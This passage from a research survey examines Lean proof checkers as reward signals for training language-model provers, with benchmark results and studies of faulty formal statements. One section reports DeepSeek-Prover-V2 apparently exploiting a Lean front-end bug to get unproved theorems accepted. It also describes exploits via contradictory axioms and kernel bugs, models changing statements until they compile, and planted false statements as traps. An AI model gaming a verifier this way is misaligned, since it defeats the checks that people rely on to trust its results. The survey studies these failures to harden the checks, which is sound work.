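Lin and colleagues started with no examples of such thoughts. They showed GPT-4 about 52,000 steps from human proofs, including the tactic used in each, and asked it to write the thought that would lead to that tactic. This is rationalization again, with a tactic in place of an answer. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model on these examples, had it attempt each theorem 32 times, and also trained on the thoughts and tactics from the proofs that Lean accepted.

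They also ran expert iteration without thoughts, which shows how much each part contributed. The scores are for miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem:

| Training | InternLM2 | InternLM2-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Human proofs, tactics only | 29.5% | 41.3% |
| Plus expert iteration without thoughts | 30.7% | 43.0% |
| Plus GPT-4's thoughts, no expert iteration | 32.8% | 43.4% |
| Plus GPT-4's thoughts and one round of expert iteration | 34.0% | 45.4% |

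On the first model, expert iteration alone raised the score by 1.2 points, the thoughts raised it by 3.3, and both together raised it by 4.5, about the sum of the separate gains. A second round raised the score to 34.8%, and doubling the number of attempts raised it to 36.1%. Some of the benefit of the thoughts probably comes from GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one being trained, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could invent useful thoughts on its own.

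Lean checks the tactics but not the thoughts. In one accepted proof, the thought contains a calculation error that was harmless because an automated tactic redid the arithmetic. Training on such a proof would reinforce the faulty thought along with the valid tactics. Reasoning-level false positives can therefore still occur in the informal part of a trace, even when the formal part is certain to be correct.

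AlphaProof's developers combined the two signals in another way to train their translator. For problems that experts had already formalized, the translator wrote a rationale followed by a formal statement. The developers kept both if a low-compute version of AlphaProof could prove the new statement equivalent to the expert's. This loop, which they compare to STaR, expanded the training set from about 7,000 examples to about 70,000. Requiring an exact match would have rejected many correct translations, since people can write the same statement in many ways.

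### Provers in 2025 and 2026

Some older benchmarks no longer separate the best provers. AlphaProof reached 99.6% on miniF2F. By August 2026, Logical Intelligence's prover Aleph had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from decades of the Putnam competition. The company's *Aleph prover* reports an average of about six hours and $74 per problem. In an earlier comparison, the company listed Aleph at 99.4%, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 at 86% and a system called Hilbert at 69%. At the 2025 Putnam, Axiom Math's prover solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the competition and the other four within days.

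Provers still have plenty of room to improve on harder collections of theorems. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) reports results on FormalQualBench, a set of theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. Logical Intelligence compared provers on theorems that the evaluation project MathArena collected from recent research papers, and on a set of 55 formalization problems. Both sets of results date from May 2026, so newer systems may well do better.

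| Benchmark | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| FormalQualBench | 23 | MerLean-Prover 10, OpenGauss 8 |
| Theorems from research papers | 41 | Aleph 14; Aristotle, GPT 5.5 and GPT 5.4 7 each; Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 6 each |
| Lean formalization problems | 55 | Aleph 27, Seed Prover 26, Aristotle 24 |

Another benchmark, lean-eval, takes new problems from the public. It is meant for hard problems that usually have a known informal solution, and it checks submissions automatically. Axiom Prover is first on its *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, with 264 problems solved.

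These scores are weak evidence of Lean's value as a *training* reward. MerLean-Prover does no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of its own. It runs existing language models as agents that plan a proof, check the plan and write the Lean code, and it revises the plan when a proof fails. Lean's feedback guides the search without changing the models. The system also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam. A strong general model with a well-designed search can therefore compete with specialized provers, and a leaderboard does not show how much of a result is due to training, search or spending.

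Research mathematics also demands skills that a training loop built on ready-made statements may not develop. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) gave frontier models 341 advanced theorems with informal proofs. The models had to supply missing definitions and intermediate lemmas before they could formalize the arguments, and success depended more on this than on the field of mathematics. Hubert and colleagues describe a similar limit for AlphaProof, which works with a fixed library of concepts and does not build new theory.

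### A proof with 17 million lines

Proof checking scales to research mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines long, although the hypothesis takes only two lines to state in Mathlib. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

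By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. A person would need years to read a proof that long. One checker took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took just over three minutes on 64, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

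The verification establishes that the theorem is true, but not how the developers trained the model or whether Lean's verdicts served as a reward. A single verdict on 17 million lines would be too sparse a signal to learn from, so a system that learned from proofs of this size would need rewards for much smaller pieces.

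## What can a proof checker get wrong or fail to cover?

The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. People can check the meaning of a two-line statement like Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, which builds on a well-reviewed library, but a training system may use millions of machine-written statements that nobody has read.

### Proving the wrong thing

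Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example from an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite word *W* in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period *N*. To express that *N* is minimal, the formal version assumed that no smaller number is a period:

```
∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N'
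```

Here `N'` ranges over the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word, and no word can satisfy the assumption. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can finish in a few lines without doing any combinatorics. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem is *vacuous*, meaning it is true only because nothing meets its assumptions. Requiring `N'` to be positive would fix the statement.

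Definitions can also behave oddly. Mathlib gives division a value for every input, and it sets anything divided by zero to zero. This is consistent, but it makes some strange claims provable:

```
theorem odd_root : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

In ordinary algebra, no number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0. In Lean, *x* = 0 does.

One problem in the benchmark FormalMath compares the set *M* of numbers *a*² + 1 with the set *N* of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, for positive integers *a* and *b*. Since the second expression equals (*b* − 2)² + 1, *N* contains all of *M* and also the number 1. The formal version used natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero and 1 − 4 is 0, so *b* = 1, 2 and 3 all give 5 instead of 2, 1 and 2. The formal *N* therefore lacks 1 and 2 and lies inside *M* instead of containing it, so the prover was given a false statement to prove.

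A false statement mostly wastes search time, unless the system also tries to disprove statements, as AlphaProof does. A vacuous statement, whose assumptions contradict each other, is worse as training data because the model gets the full reward for spotting the contradiction.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such faults and ran them on miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The programs produced 4,833 findings, and the software certified the fault in 398 of them, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions conflict.

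Neither number is an error rate. The audit covered 13 overlapping versions of the five benchmarks, including seven of miniF2F, so it counted some faults repeatedly. Most findings are only warnings. The largest group is 1,518 divisions where the checker could not establish that the divisor is nonzero, and many of these are harmless. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398 certified faults, mostly because its files declare axioms. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 certified faults in 5,560 problems, or about 2.5 per 100. But the programs cannot check whether a consistent statement matches the original problem, so they miss many mistranslations.

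Faults in problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 unprovable problems with certified faults and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered pass rates on ProofNet.

The mismatch is larger when a system has to translate the problem before proving it. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports discrepancies between the formal and informal statements in more than half of the benchmark's problems. After the researchers repaired the benchmark, accuracy on translation and proof combined rose from 40% to 70%.

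### How often machine translation fails

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured autoformalization on 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation was accepted if it compiled in Lean and two language models each rated it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. For the two newest models in the paper's table, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

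| Translator | Compiles | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, drafting and Lean feedback | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

For GPT-5.2 with tools, human reviewers confirmed that at least 23.8% of the statements compiled but were wrong. One was that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity. This is false in Mathlib, which defines the inverse of a singular matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions but lacks the identity.

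Much of the unfaithfulness came from giving the model access to Lean's error messages. Adding that tool alone raised the number of statements that compiled from 54 to 203, and the number that also passed the faithfulness test from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the test rose from 9 to 76. The model was revising its code until it compiled, sometimes changing the meaning of the statement. Rewarding compilation during training would presumably encourage the same behavior.

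The newer models seem to make far fewer translation mistakes. The judge rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a follow-up review by two language models attributed only 4 of those rejections to translator error. That review had missed about one in six errors on earlier data, and nobody checked the translations that the judge accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

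A fixed judge becomes less useful as translation systems improve. Suppose it misjudges 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones. If a system mistranslates 30% of the time, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct, but if it mistranslates 1% of the time, only 8% are correct.

A program can try to prove a translation equivalent to an expert's version, but *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) points out that this rejects correct statements that are formulated differently. The paper instead tests whether a translation supports a set of auxiliary theorems that the intended statement should support. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, combines a search for counterexamples with an alignment score and checks for forbidden axioms and tactics.

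Experts also make mistakes when they formalise theorem statements. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing 50 statements by hand and reviewed each one in depth. Language models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of them. For seven others, the audit found assumptions missing from the published Annals paper, mostly trivial ones. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements of research problems, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026. Human review doesn't remove the problem, but human and machine review together have worked well so far, and no one has found another error in the 50 statements since their release.

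These errors matter most when the reward is for solving the informal problem. Gupta and Joshi report that the formal check in JURY-RL, which translates an answer before trying to prove it, has a precision of 84.5%, so 15.5% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

### When the two logics disagree

Translating a puzzle into a proof checker's language can change its answer even when every sentence is preserved. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) trained models on rule-based puzzles, with rewards from a simple program that chains rules together. To test Lean as a replacement for that program, they translated 187 of the yes-or-no questions. Lean's results matched the benchmark's answers on 104 of the 105 true items (99.0%) but only 30 of the 82 false ones (36.6%).

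Suppose a puzzle's premises include that Anne is kind, the question is whether Anne is helpful, and no rule connects the two. The benchmark's answer is "false" because it makes a *closed-world* assumption, under which whatever doesn't follow from the premises counts as false. Lean uses classical logic, in which calling a claim false requires a proof of its negation. The premises don't prove that Anne is helpful or that she isn't, so Lean can't confirm either answer. Bao and colleagues created 20 items with the answer "false" by deleting a rule that the conclusion depended on, and Lean confirmed none of those answers.

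If Lean were the only checker, a model would usually get no reward for correctly answering "false". This false negative is systematic, and better translation would not remove it. Bao and colleagues avoid it by using Lean for true items and the rule-chaining program for false ones. They also suggest adding an axiom that turns "cannot be derived" into "false", which would bring Lean's logic closer to the benchmark's.

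### Faults below the statement

A trained prover had already got past a proof checker when Gupta and Joshi cited an earlier survey that considered such checkers impossible for a policy to trick. In May 2025, Rute (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in Lean's front end, the part that reads source code before the kernel checks it. The proofs used a tactic that searches for a missing step and leaves a gap if it finds none. Lean normally warns about the gap, but the tactic combined with a particular type error caused Lean to drop the theorem silently, so the kernel never examined it. The checking script then treated the lack of an error message as success.

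Rute wrote that the model had learned this combination. The proofs did benefit from it, but we can't tell from three cases how often the model was rewarded for it in training. Rute later noted that nobody in the discussion had seen the model's reasoning, and that the step might have looked legitimate in that context.

Lean 4.20.0 fixed the bug. The Lean community also released *comparator*, which checks finished proofs against a short list of permitted axioms and forbids some risky tactics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using checks this strict in the training reward as well as in the final evaluation.

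A simpler problem is that a file can declare a claim as an axiom, which a prover can then cite without proving it. According to Rute and Zhu (2025), some of the axioms in ProverBench contradict each other, so a model could use them to prove anything. They also describe an incorrectly formalized miniF2F problem that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 apparently exploited and another prover failed to solve. Later code can also cite a statement as fact when its proof is only the placeholder `sorry`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a newer keyword, `proof_wanted`, which prevents this.

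Lean's `native_decide` tactic adds an axiom that trusts the result of compiled code, so a bug anywhere in the compiler can make Lean accept a false theorem. Using the tactic isn't necessarily cheating. In *A more robust RL pipeline*, a post on Lean's discussion forum, GasStationManager (2025) found it in 11 of one prover's miniF2F solutions, and the one described in detail used it only to count a small set. But the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the danger in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). It used GPT-5.6 to review code, found a flaw in a function that extracts substrings, and exploited it to make Lean mark a nonsensical proof as checked. Lean 4.34 includes a fix.

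Lean's kernel had two serious bugs in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol helped find the first, and comparator was not vulnerable to it, according to the release note from Lean (2026). The second got past comparator, according to the next note from Lean (2026). It was found through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. A week-old version of an independent checker also accepted the fake proof because of an unrelated bug, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. A prover could reach this bug only by running a program that sends definitions directly to the kernel, so a training system that accepts only ordinary tactic proofs would have been much less exposed.

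In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two practitioners bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of an apparently significant result will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max expects that one will, arguing that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat and that Lean is now an obvious place to apply it. Thomas, who writes programs that extend Lean, expects more bugs but thinks the exploits will be brittle. For instance, writing out the fake Collatz definition as ordinary source code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. He concedes that this analysis barely addresses misformalized statements, which seem the more likely way for a false result to go undetected.

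The most useful proposal for training may be GasStationManager's, which is to plant statements known to be false and raise an alarm if the model "proves" one. A variant includes a statement and its negation and checks whether the model proves both, so nobody needs to know which is true. This provides the kind of outside information that Moya and colleagues showed a training record otherwise lacks. A system like AlphaProof could run this check with little compute. It would catch faults in the checker and contradictory axioms, but not a consistent statement that fails to express what was intended. GasStationManager also worries that discarding models caught this way might select for models that avoid the trap.

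### How much can people state formally?

In mathematics, Browning and colleagues give the best recent measure. They read all 207 papers that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published from 2020 to mid-2026, and stated the main theorems of 50 in Lean. A paper can belong to more than one field:

| Field | Papers | Stated in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 |
| Number theory | 50 | 20 |
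| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 |
| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 |
| Topological and Lie groups | 16 | 0 |

The team started with the easiest statements, so these are not upper limits. It rated 74 papers at the two highest levels of difficulty and stated none of their theorems. For 30 of these papers, writing the definitions alone would be a major research project. Theorems in areas such as symplectic geometry are often impossible to state with the current library. Authors also leave conventions implicit. For instance, "solution" of a differential equation has several meanings, and authors don't always specify which one they mean.

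Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* lists cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems among the software that people have verified with tools like Lean. The work has been slow and error-prone even for experts. A proof covers only the properties that someone specified. *Who watches the watchers* (2026) describes feeding many malformed files to a verified compression library, which exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime and a crash in a part of the library that had no specification.

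Optimists argue that formal proof is quickly becoming easier. Models produced formal proofs for 40 of Browning and colleagues' 50 theorems within seven weeks of the statements being released, although the teams could use any amount of computation and human help. Galois expects AI to open theorem proving to people who aren't experts. GasStationManager says formal proof could let people trust the work of systems smarter than themselves. An AI-managed library is already adding definitions, though Browning and colleagues insist that each would still need careful review.

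Sceptics reply that the effort needed to produce proofs is falling faster than the effort needed to write trustworthy statements. In the same forum discussion, Rute observed that formal proof is out of reach for most real-world questions, so people will need other kinds of checks too. There is no agreed formal statement of whether a plan is wise or an explanation is fair, and easier translation into formal language would not supply one. Even simple everyday inference can fit formal proof badly. For example, someone who sees no 3 a.m. train on a timetable concludes that there isn't one, which is closed-world reasoning. The optimists seem likely to be right about much of mathematics and well-specified software, but easier proofs don't resolve the sceptics' concern about everyday judgment.

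Training only on statements that people can already formalize would also narrow what a model learns. The translation system for ArXivLean, a benchmark of recent research theorems, is instructed to exclude statements that need definitions missing from Mathlib, so provers never have to supply those definitions. Zhang and colleagues saw a possible result of such specialization in two models built to write Lean proofs, which produced acceptable translations of only 4.6% to 6.2% of the textbook statements, compared with 19.8% to 27.3% for general models given one attempt. Part of the gap arose because the provers ignored the instructions and tried to write a proof, which their training had rewarded.

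## Which signal trains better when both are tried on the same problems?

Formal checks cover a narrow range of problems and take a lot of work to set up, so they are worth using only if training with them produces better models on the problems they cover. Testing this requires training the same model on the same problems with and without the check. Four studies have come close to doing this, three on logic puzzles and one on mathematics problems with short answers.

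### Self-teaching with certified steps

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of the four, added a formal check to STaR. It used PrOntoQA, a set of puzzles that list rules such as "every dog is a mammal" and then ask whether a statement is true or false. An answer key filters rationales poorly on these puzzles because guessing works half the time.

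Their tool, LogicGuide, blocks invalid steps while the model is writing:

1. The model restates every rule and fact in a formal language, along with the statement to prove or disprove. The tool enforces correct syntax here but cannot tell whether the translation is right.
2. To draw a conclusion, the model writes a marker that calls the tool. A theorem-proving program named Peano then lists everything that follows in one step from the formal rules and the conclusions so far.
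3. The tool rules out any token that would not continue one of the listed conclusions. The model's own probabilities decide among the rest.
4. The model repeats the conclusion in English and carries on.

In one puzzle, Alex is a sheep, sheep are bitter, sheep are vertebrates and vertebrates are mammals. The first list would include "Alex is bitter" and "Alex is a vertebrate" but not "Alex is a mammal", which takes two steps. The question was whether Alex is not bitter, which can be answered in one step, but GPT-3 first drew 13 other valid conclusions that didn't help answer it.

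A model can also run out of helpful steps and guess. Peano tracks whether the model has proved or disproved the statement, so the researchers could separate *certified* answers from correct guesses.

Poesia and colleagues ran two rounds of STaR on LLaMA 13B, with 200 puzzles per round. Without the tool, the model did not improve meaningfully when trained on all its right answers. With the tool, training on all right answers raised accuracy on new puzzles from 72% to 80% after one round, and training only on certified answers raised it to as much as 86%.

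The comparison between 80% and 86% is the most informative one here, because both runs used the tool and only the filter changed. In the first round, the certified traces were a subset of the traces with right answers, so the stricter filter did better with less data. The result is also consistent with some right answers being lucky guesses. If the model had guessed whenever it could not derive an answer, 72% accuracy would mean that 39% of its right answers were lucky. The true share was probably lower, since guided models usually answered "unknown" when they had no inferences left.

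The experiment is small and the model is obsolete. The puzzles were also chosen to suit the method. Poesia and colleagues left a second puzzle set, ProofWriter, out of this test because many of its answers can be guessed from the wording, and a model quickly learns to do this when fine-tuned.

Translation mistakes in the first step rarely led to a formally derived wrong answer. This happened in 1.6% of guided solutions across tests of three models, mostly because LLaMA had dropped a "not". More often, a bad translation left the model unable to derive anything, for instance because it had used two names for the same relation. That kind of mistake loses a training example but does not add a misleading one.

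### From puzzles to exam questions

Most reasoning questions have no formal version, so it matters whether training on certified puzzles helps with other problems. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct puzzle solutions, written either with or without LogicGuide. They then tested it on ReClor, a set of four-option questions from exams such as the LSAT, where it had to reason in ordinary language.

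| Training of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Accuracy on ReClor |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| Its solutions written without the tool | 58.3% |
| Its solutions written with the tool | 65.0% |

In one question, a traveler avoids an airline because of its poor safety record. The best objection is that most of the airline's flights use a dangerous airport, but the traveler's flight does not. Only the model trained on guided solutions chose this answer. The other two models chose an option about a nonstop flight.

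Part of the gain over the original model may come from style. The original model wrote long analyses and in one example decided that none of the four options was right, while both trained versions answered briefly and chose an option. The 6.7-point gap between the two trained versions is harder to explain by style, but it could be due to chance. Poesia and colleagues do not give the number of ReClor questions, but the percentages would fit a test of only 120, which would make the gap eight questions. The models ranked in a similar order on six legal tasks about whether a case meets the conditions for diversity jurisdiction, which makes chance a little less likely.

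### Making the majority prove its answer

Training on majority votes needs no answer key but tends to collapse, as described earlier. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vote but adds a proof to check the winning answer. The policy writes eight responses to each question, and the most frequent answer becomes the proposed answer. A 32-billion-parameter model translates the question and proposed answer into Lean, a second model of that size checks the translation, and a third model makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. If any attempt succeeds, every response with the proposed answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

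One problem is to find the maximum of *xy*(72 − 3*x* − 4*y*) when *x* and *y* are positive and 3*x* + 4*y* is less than 72. The correct answer, 1152, occurs at *x* = 8 and *y* = 6. A 72-billion-parameter model misjudged this answer after setting *x* equal to *y*. The prover found a proof that no larger value is possible.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems without using the answers. They also trained the same models with other rewards, including the true answers. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks, five of them mathematical:

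| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| 72-billion-parameter judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Answer key written by the same 72-billion-parameter model | 35.1 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Proof gate, no reward if the proof fails | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof gate with a fallback reward | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
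| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The full method beat the vote and the judge on all three models and roughly matched training on true answers. The tie on Qwen2.5-7B hides a difference, though. Averaging the five mathematical benchmarks alone gives 48.4 for true answers and 46.9 for the proof gate, which caught up mainly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. (A separate table of single-attempt scores puts the proof gate ahead on mathematics, by 48.1 to 46.6.)

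The proof gate made the harmful mistake, accepting a wrong answer, less often than the judge. Its precision on the training problems was 84.5%, as mentioned earlier, against 75.9% for the judge. But it also accepted fewer of the correct answers, 88.0% against 96.1%. If half of the proposed answers are correct, the gate accepts about 16% of wrong answers and the judge about 31%. *J*, the measure of verifier accuracy introduced earlier, is then 0.72 for the gate and 0.66 for the judge, a modest difference for such an elaborate system.

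The system is also slow. With true answers as the signal, a training step on the 7-billion-parameter model took about 100 seconds. Proof checking added about 200 seconds when all the questions were new, while the judge added about 80. The added time fell as training went on because the system reused stored verdicts.

### How much of the gain comes from the proof?

When no proof succeeds, JURY-RL switches to a fallback reward called ResZero. Let *α* be the majority's share of the responses. For a response outside the majority, let *z* be the share of the *other* responses outside the majority that gave the same answer, and let *z̄* be the average of *z* over that group. The rewards are

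$$\text{majority: } -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 \qquad\qquad \text{others: } \alpha(z-\bar z) + c\alpha^2$$

where *c*, the strength of the penalty on the majority, is 0.01. Take the earlier example, in which the correct answer is 12 but 15 wins the vote, and suppose that Lean rightly refuses to certify 15:

| Response | Advantage under majority vote | ResZero reward | Advantage under ResZero |
|---|---|---|---|
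| 12 (three responses) | −1 | +0.086 | +0.84 |
| 15 (four responses) | +1 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| 9 (one response) | −1 | −0.248 | −2.42 |

The fallback rewards the runner-up in the vote, which happens to be correct here, although no proof supports it. If 15 had been correct and the prover had failed to find a proof, the numbers would be the same and training would reinforce a wrong answer.

The fallback was used for 47% of groups at the start of training on Qwen2.5-7B and 29% after 400 steps. It could rarely have picked out correct answers, because 78% to 85% of the groups with a wrong majority contained no correct response. In those groups, it could only move reward from one wrong answer to another. It probably helps by keeping the answers varied. For example, if the four responses outside the majority were all different, each would have an advantage of +1 and each majority response −1, because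 GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges even very small rewards.

Without the fallback, the proof gate changed the average by +0.8, −0.3 and +1.8 points on the three models compared with a plain majority vote. The fallback added another 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points, so it accounts for more of the total gain than the proof does. The fallback also explains why JURY-RL beat training on true answers when the models had several attempts per problem. On Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 64.0 with the fallback, 62.5 with true answers and 61.4 with the proof gate alone. Chen and colleagues did not combine the fallback with the judge, which would have shown whether the fallback needs a proof gate.

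Another of their experiments suggests the same thing. With one proof attempt, the gate recognized only about 30% of correct answers, compared with nearly 90% with 16 attempts, yet the policy was about equally accurate in both cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than coverage. But with one attempt, most groups would have received the fallback, so the same result would appear if the fallback produced most of the improvement.

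One comparison raises doubts about all the differences in the table. Chen and colleagues tried rewarding the majority answer whenever the proof failed. The majority answer also earns the reward when the proof succeeds, so this is the same reward as a plain majority vote. Yet the two runs on Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.2 and 41.4. Unless the description leaves something out, identical rewards gave results seven points apart, almost three times the gap between the majority vote and the full method. Perhaps only one run collapsed before training ended. The published confidence intervals appear to reflect repeated sampling from a trained model, so they would not capture variation between training runs.

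The proof pipeline's use of larger outside models also complicates the comparison with majority voting, which uses none. The pipeline's three models had 32 billion parameters each, and two were built specifically for formal mathematics, while the policies in these runs had at most 7 billion. The answer key written by the 72-billion-parameter model gives some idea of how much outside knowledge helps without proofs. Training on that key nearly matched the full method on the smallest model, slightly beat it on Llama and fell two points short on Qwen2.5-7B. A fairer test would have the 32-billion-parameter models judge the answers informally and use those verdicts as the reward.

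The results outside mathematics are hard to interpret. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.0% after training with the proof gate and 45.1% after training on true answers, which looks like useful transfer. But on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the proof-trained model scored 14.7%, below the vote-trained model's 18.4%. The highest score, 22.0%, came from a run whose fallback rewarded a randomly chosen answer, so transfer to programming evidently did not depend on how accurate the reward was.

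### When a small model cannot write the proof

JURY-RL checks the answer but not the policy's reasoning. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wanted to reward the reasoning itself. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 true-or-false problems from ProverQA, which presents logic puzzles as short stories about people.

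With an ordinary outcome reward, accuracy on the hard problems rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but only 22.0% of attempts had both the right answer and valid reasoning, according to the language model that graded them. One trace went from "community-oriented" to "not self-centered" to "selfless", following the words' everyday meanings instead of the puzzle's rules. Wang and colleagues used puzzles with invented words, which may partly explain why they found much sounder reasoning after outcome training.

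The obvious remedy, having the model write a Lean proof after its reasoning, mostly failed. The model earned the top reward on 13.8% of the hard problems and 4.4% of an extra set of harder ones. The proofs that passed were typically a single line calling an automated tactic. Such a proof can show that the answer is right, but it has no connection to the written reasoning, so rewarding it does little to improve that reasoning.

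In PRoSFI, the method Chen and colleagues propose, the model reasons through the problem and then lists its steps in a fixed format. For each step, it gives the conclusion as a formula, the rule it used, and the premises or earlier steps it relied on, which must number fewer than five. An automated prover tests whether each conclusion follows from the items listed for it, so the model does not have to prove anything itself.

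In one puzzle, Hattie has moral courage, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and if Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains respect. The model reasons in two steps that Hattie stands up for her principles and therefore gains respect. A prover can easily verify both steps. A right answer earns a reward of 1 if every step passes and 0.3 otherwise, while a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.1.

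| Reward | Hard: right answer | Hard: right and sound | Extra: right answer | Extra: right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Answer and a complete Lean proof | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| Answer and verified steps | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

(The text of the paper says that direct Lean proofs lowered both accuracy and soundness. Its own results show this only for the extra set.)

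Of the right answers to the hard problems, 24% had sound reasoning after outcome training, compared with 82% after training with verified steps. The verified-step reward can keep improving the reasoning after accuracy has peaked, because it can still score responses differently when all eight have the right answer.

The method also worked on a second kind of puzzle, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With eight characters, one more than in training, the share of attempts that were both correct and sound rose from 47.9% to 80.9%, while accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.4%.

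These differences are the largest in the four studies, but they depend on a model's judgment of whether the reasoning is sound. Chen and colleagues checked 20 of the model's verdicts by hand. They agreed with all ten on traces from outcome-trained models and found the model slightly too strict on two of the ten PRoSFI traces. Five of those ten still contained an invalid deduction. The prover can miss flaws because it sees only the listed steps, and the longer reasoning before them may contain mistakes that the list leaves out.

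The two arms differed in their prompts as well as their rewards. PRoSFI's prompt required small, explicit steps, which might improve reasoning even if nothing checked them, and supplied a formal version of every premise. The paper says that the outcome-trained model also received formal premises, but the prompt it prints for that model contains only English sentences. A run with PRoSFI's prompt and a reward for the answer alone would have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the reward. The test sets were also small, with 64 hard problems and 128 extra ones, each attempted 16 times.

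### Arguing both sides in Lean

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), the newest of the four, uses questions whose answer can be true, false or unknown. For each question, the model writes a case for "true" with a Lean proof of the statement, a case for "false" with a Lean proof of its negation, and a case for "unknown", then gives a final answer. For example, if the statement is that Elian has bad taste, and the premises imply that he has good taste and cannot have both, only the proof of the negation can succeed.

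A reward for the final answer and the format applies to the whole response. Each of the three cases also has its own reward, which affects only the tokens in that case. The reward for a case depends on whether its verdict is right according to the answer key, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether the verdict agrees with the proof and the final answer. The case for "unknown" has no proof, because failing to prove either a statement or its negation doesn't show that neither can be proved.

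On Qwen3-8B, the full system averaged 96.5% over six logic benchmarks, compared with 92.7% for GRPO with a reward for the answer and format. The corresponding scores were 67.4% and 61.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 90.4% and 81.0% on Qwen3-4B. Much of the gain did not come from the training signal, as the breakdown for Qwen3-8B shows:

| Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, problems in English | 80.7% |
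| Untrained, problems translated into Lean | 90.0% |
| GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
| GRPO with a reward for the answer and format | 92.7% |
| Separate rewards for the three cases | 93.7% |
| The same, plus up to three proof repairs at test time | 96.5% |

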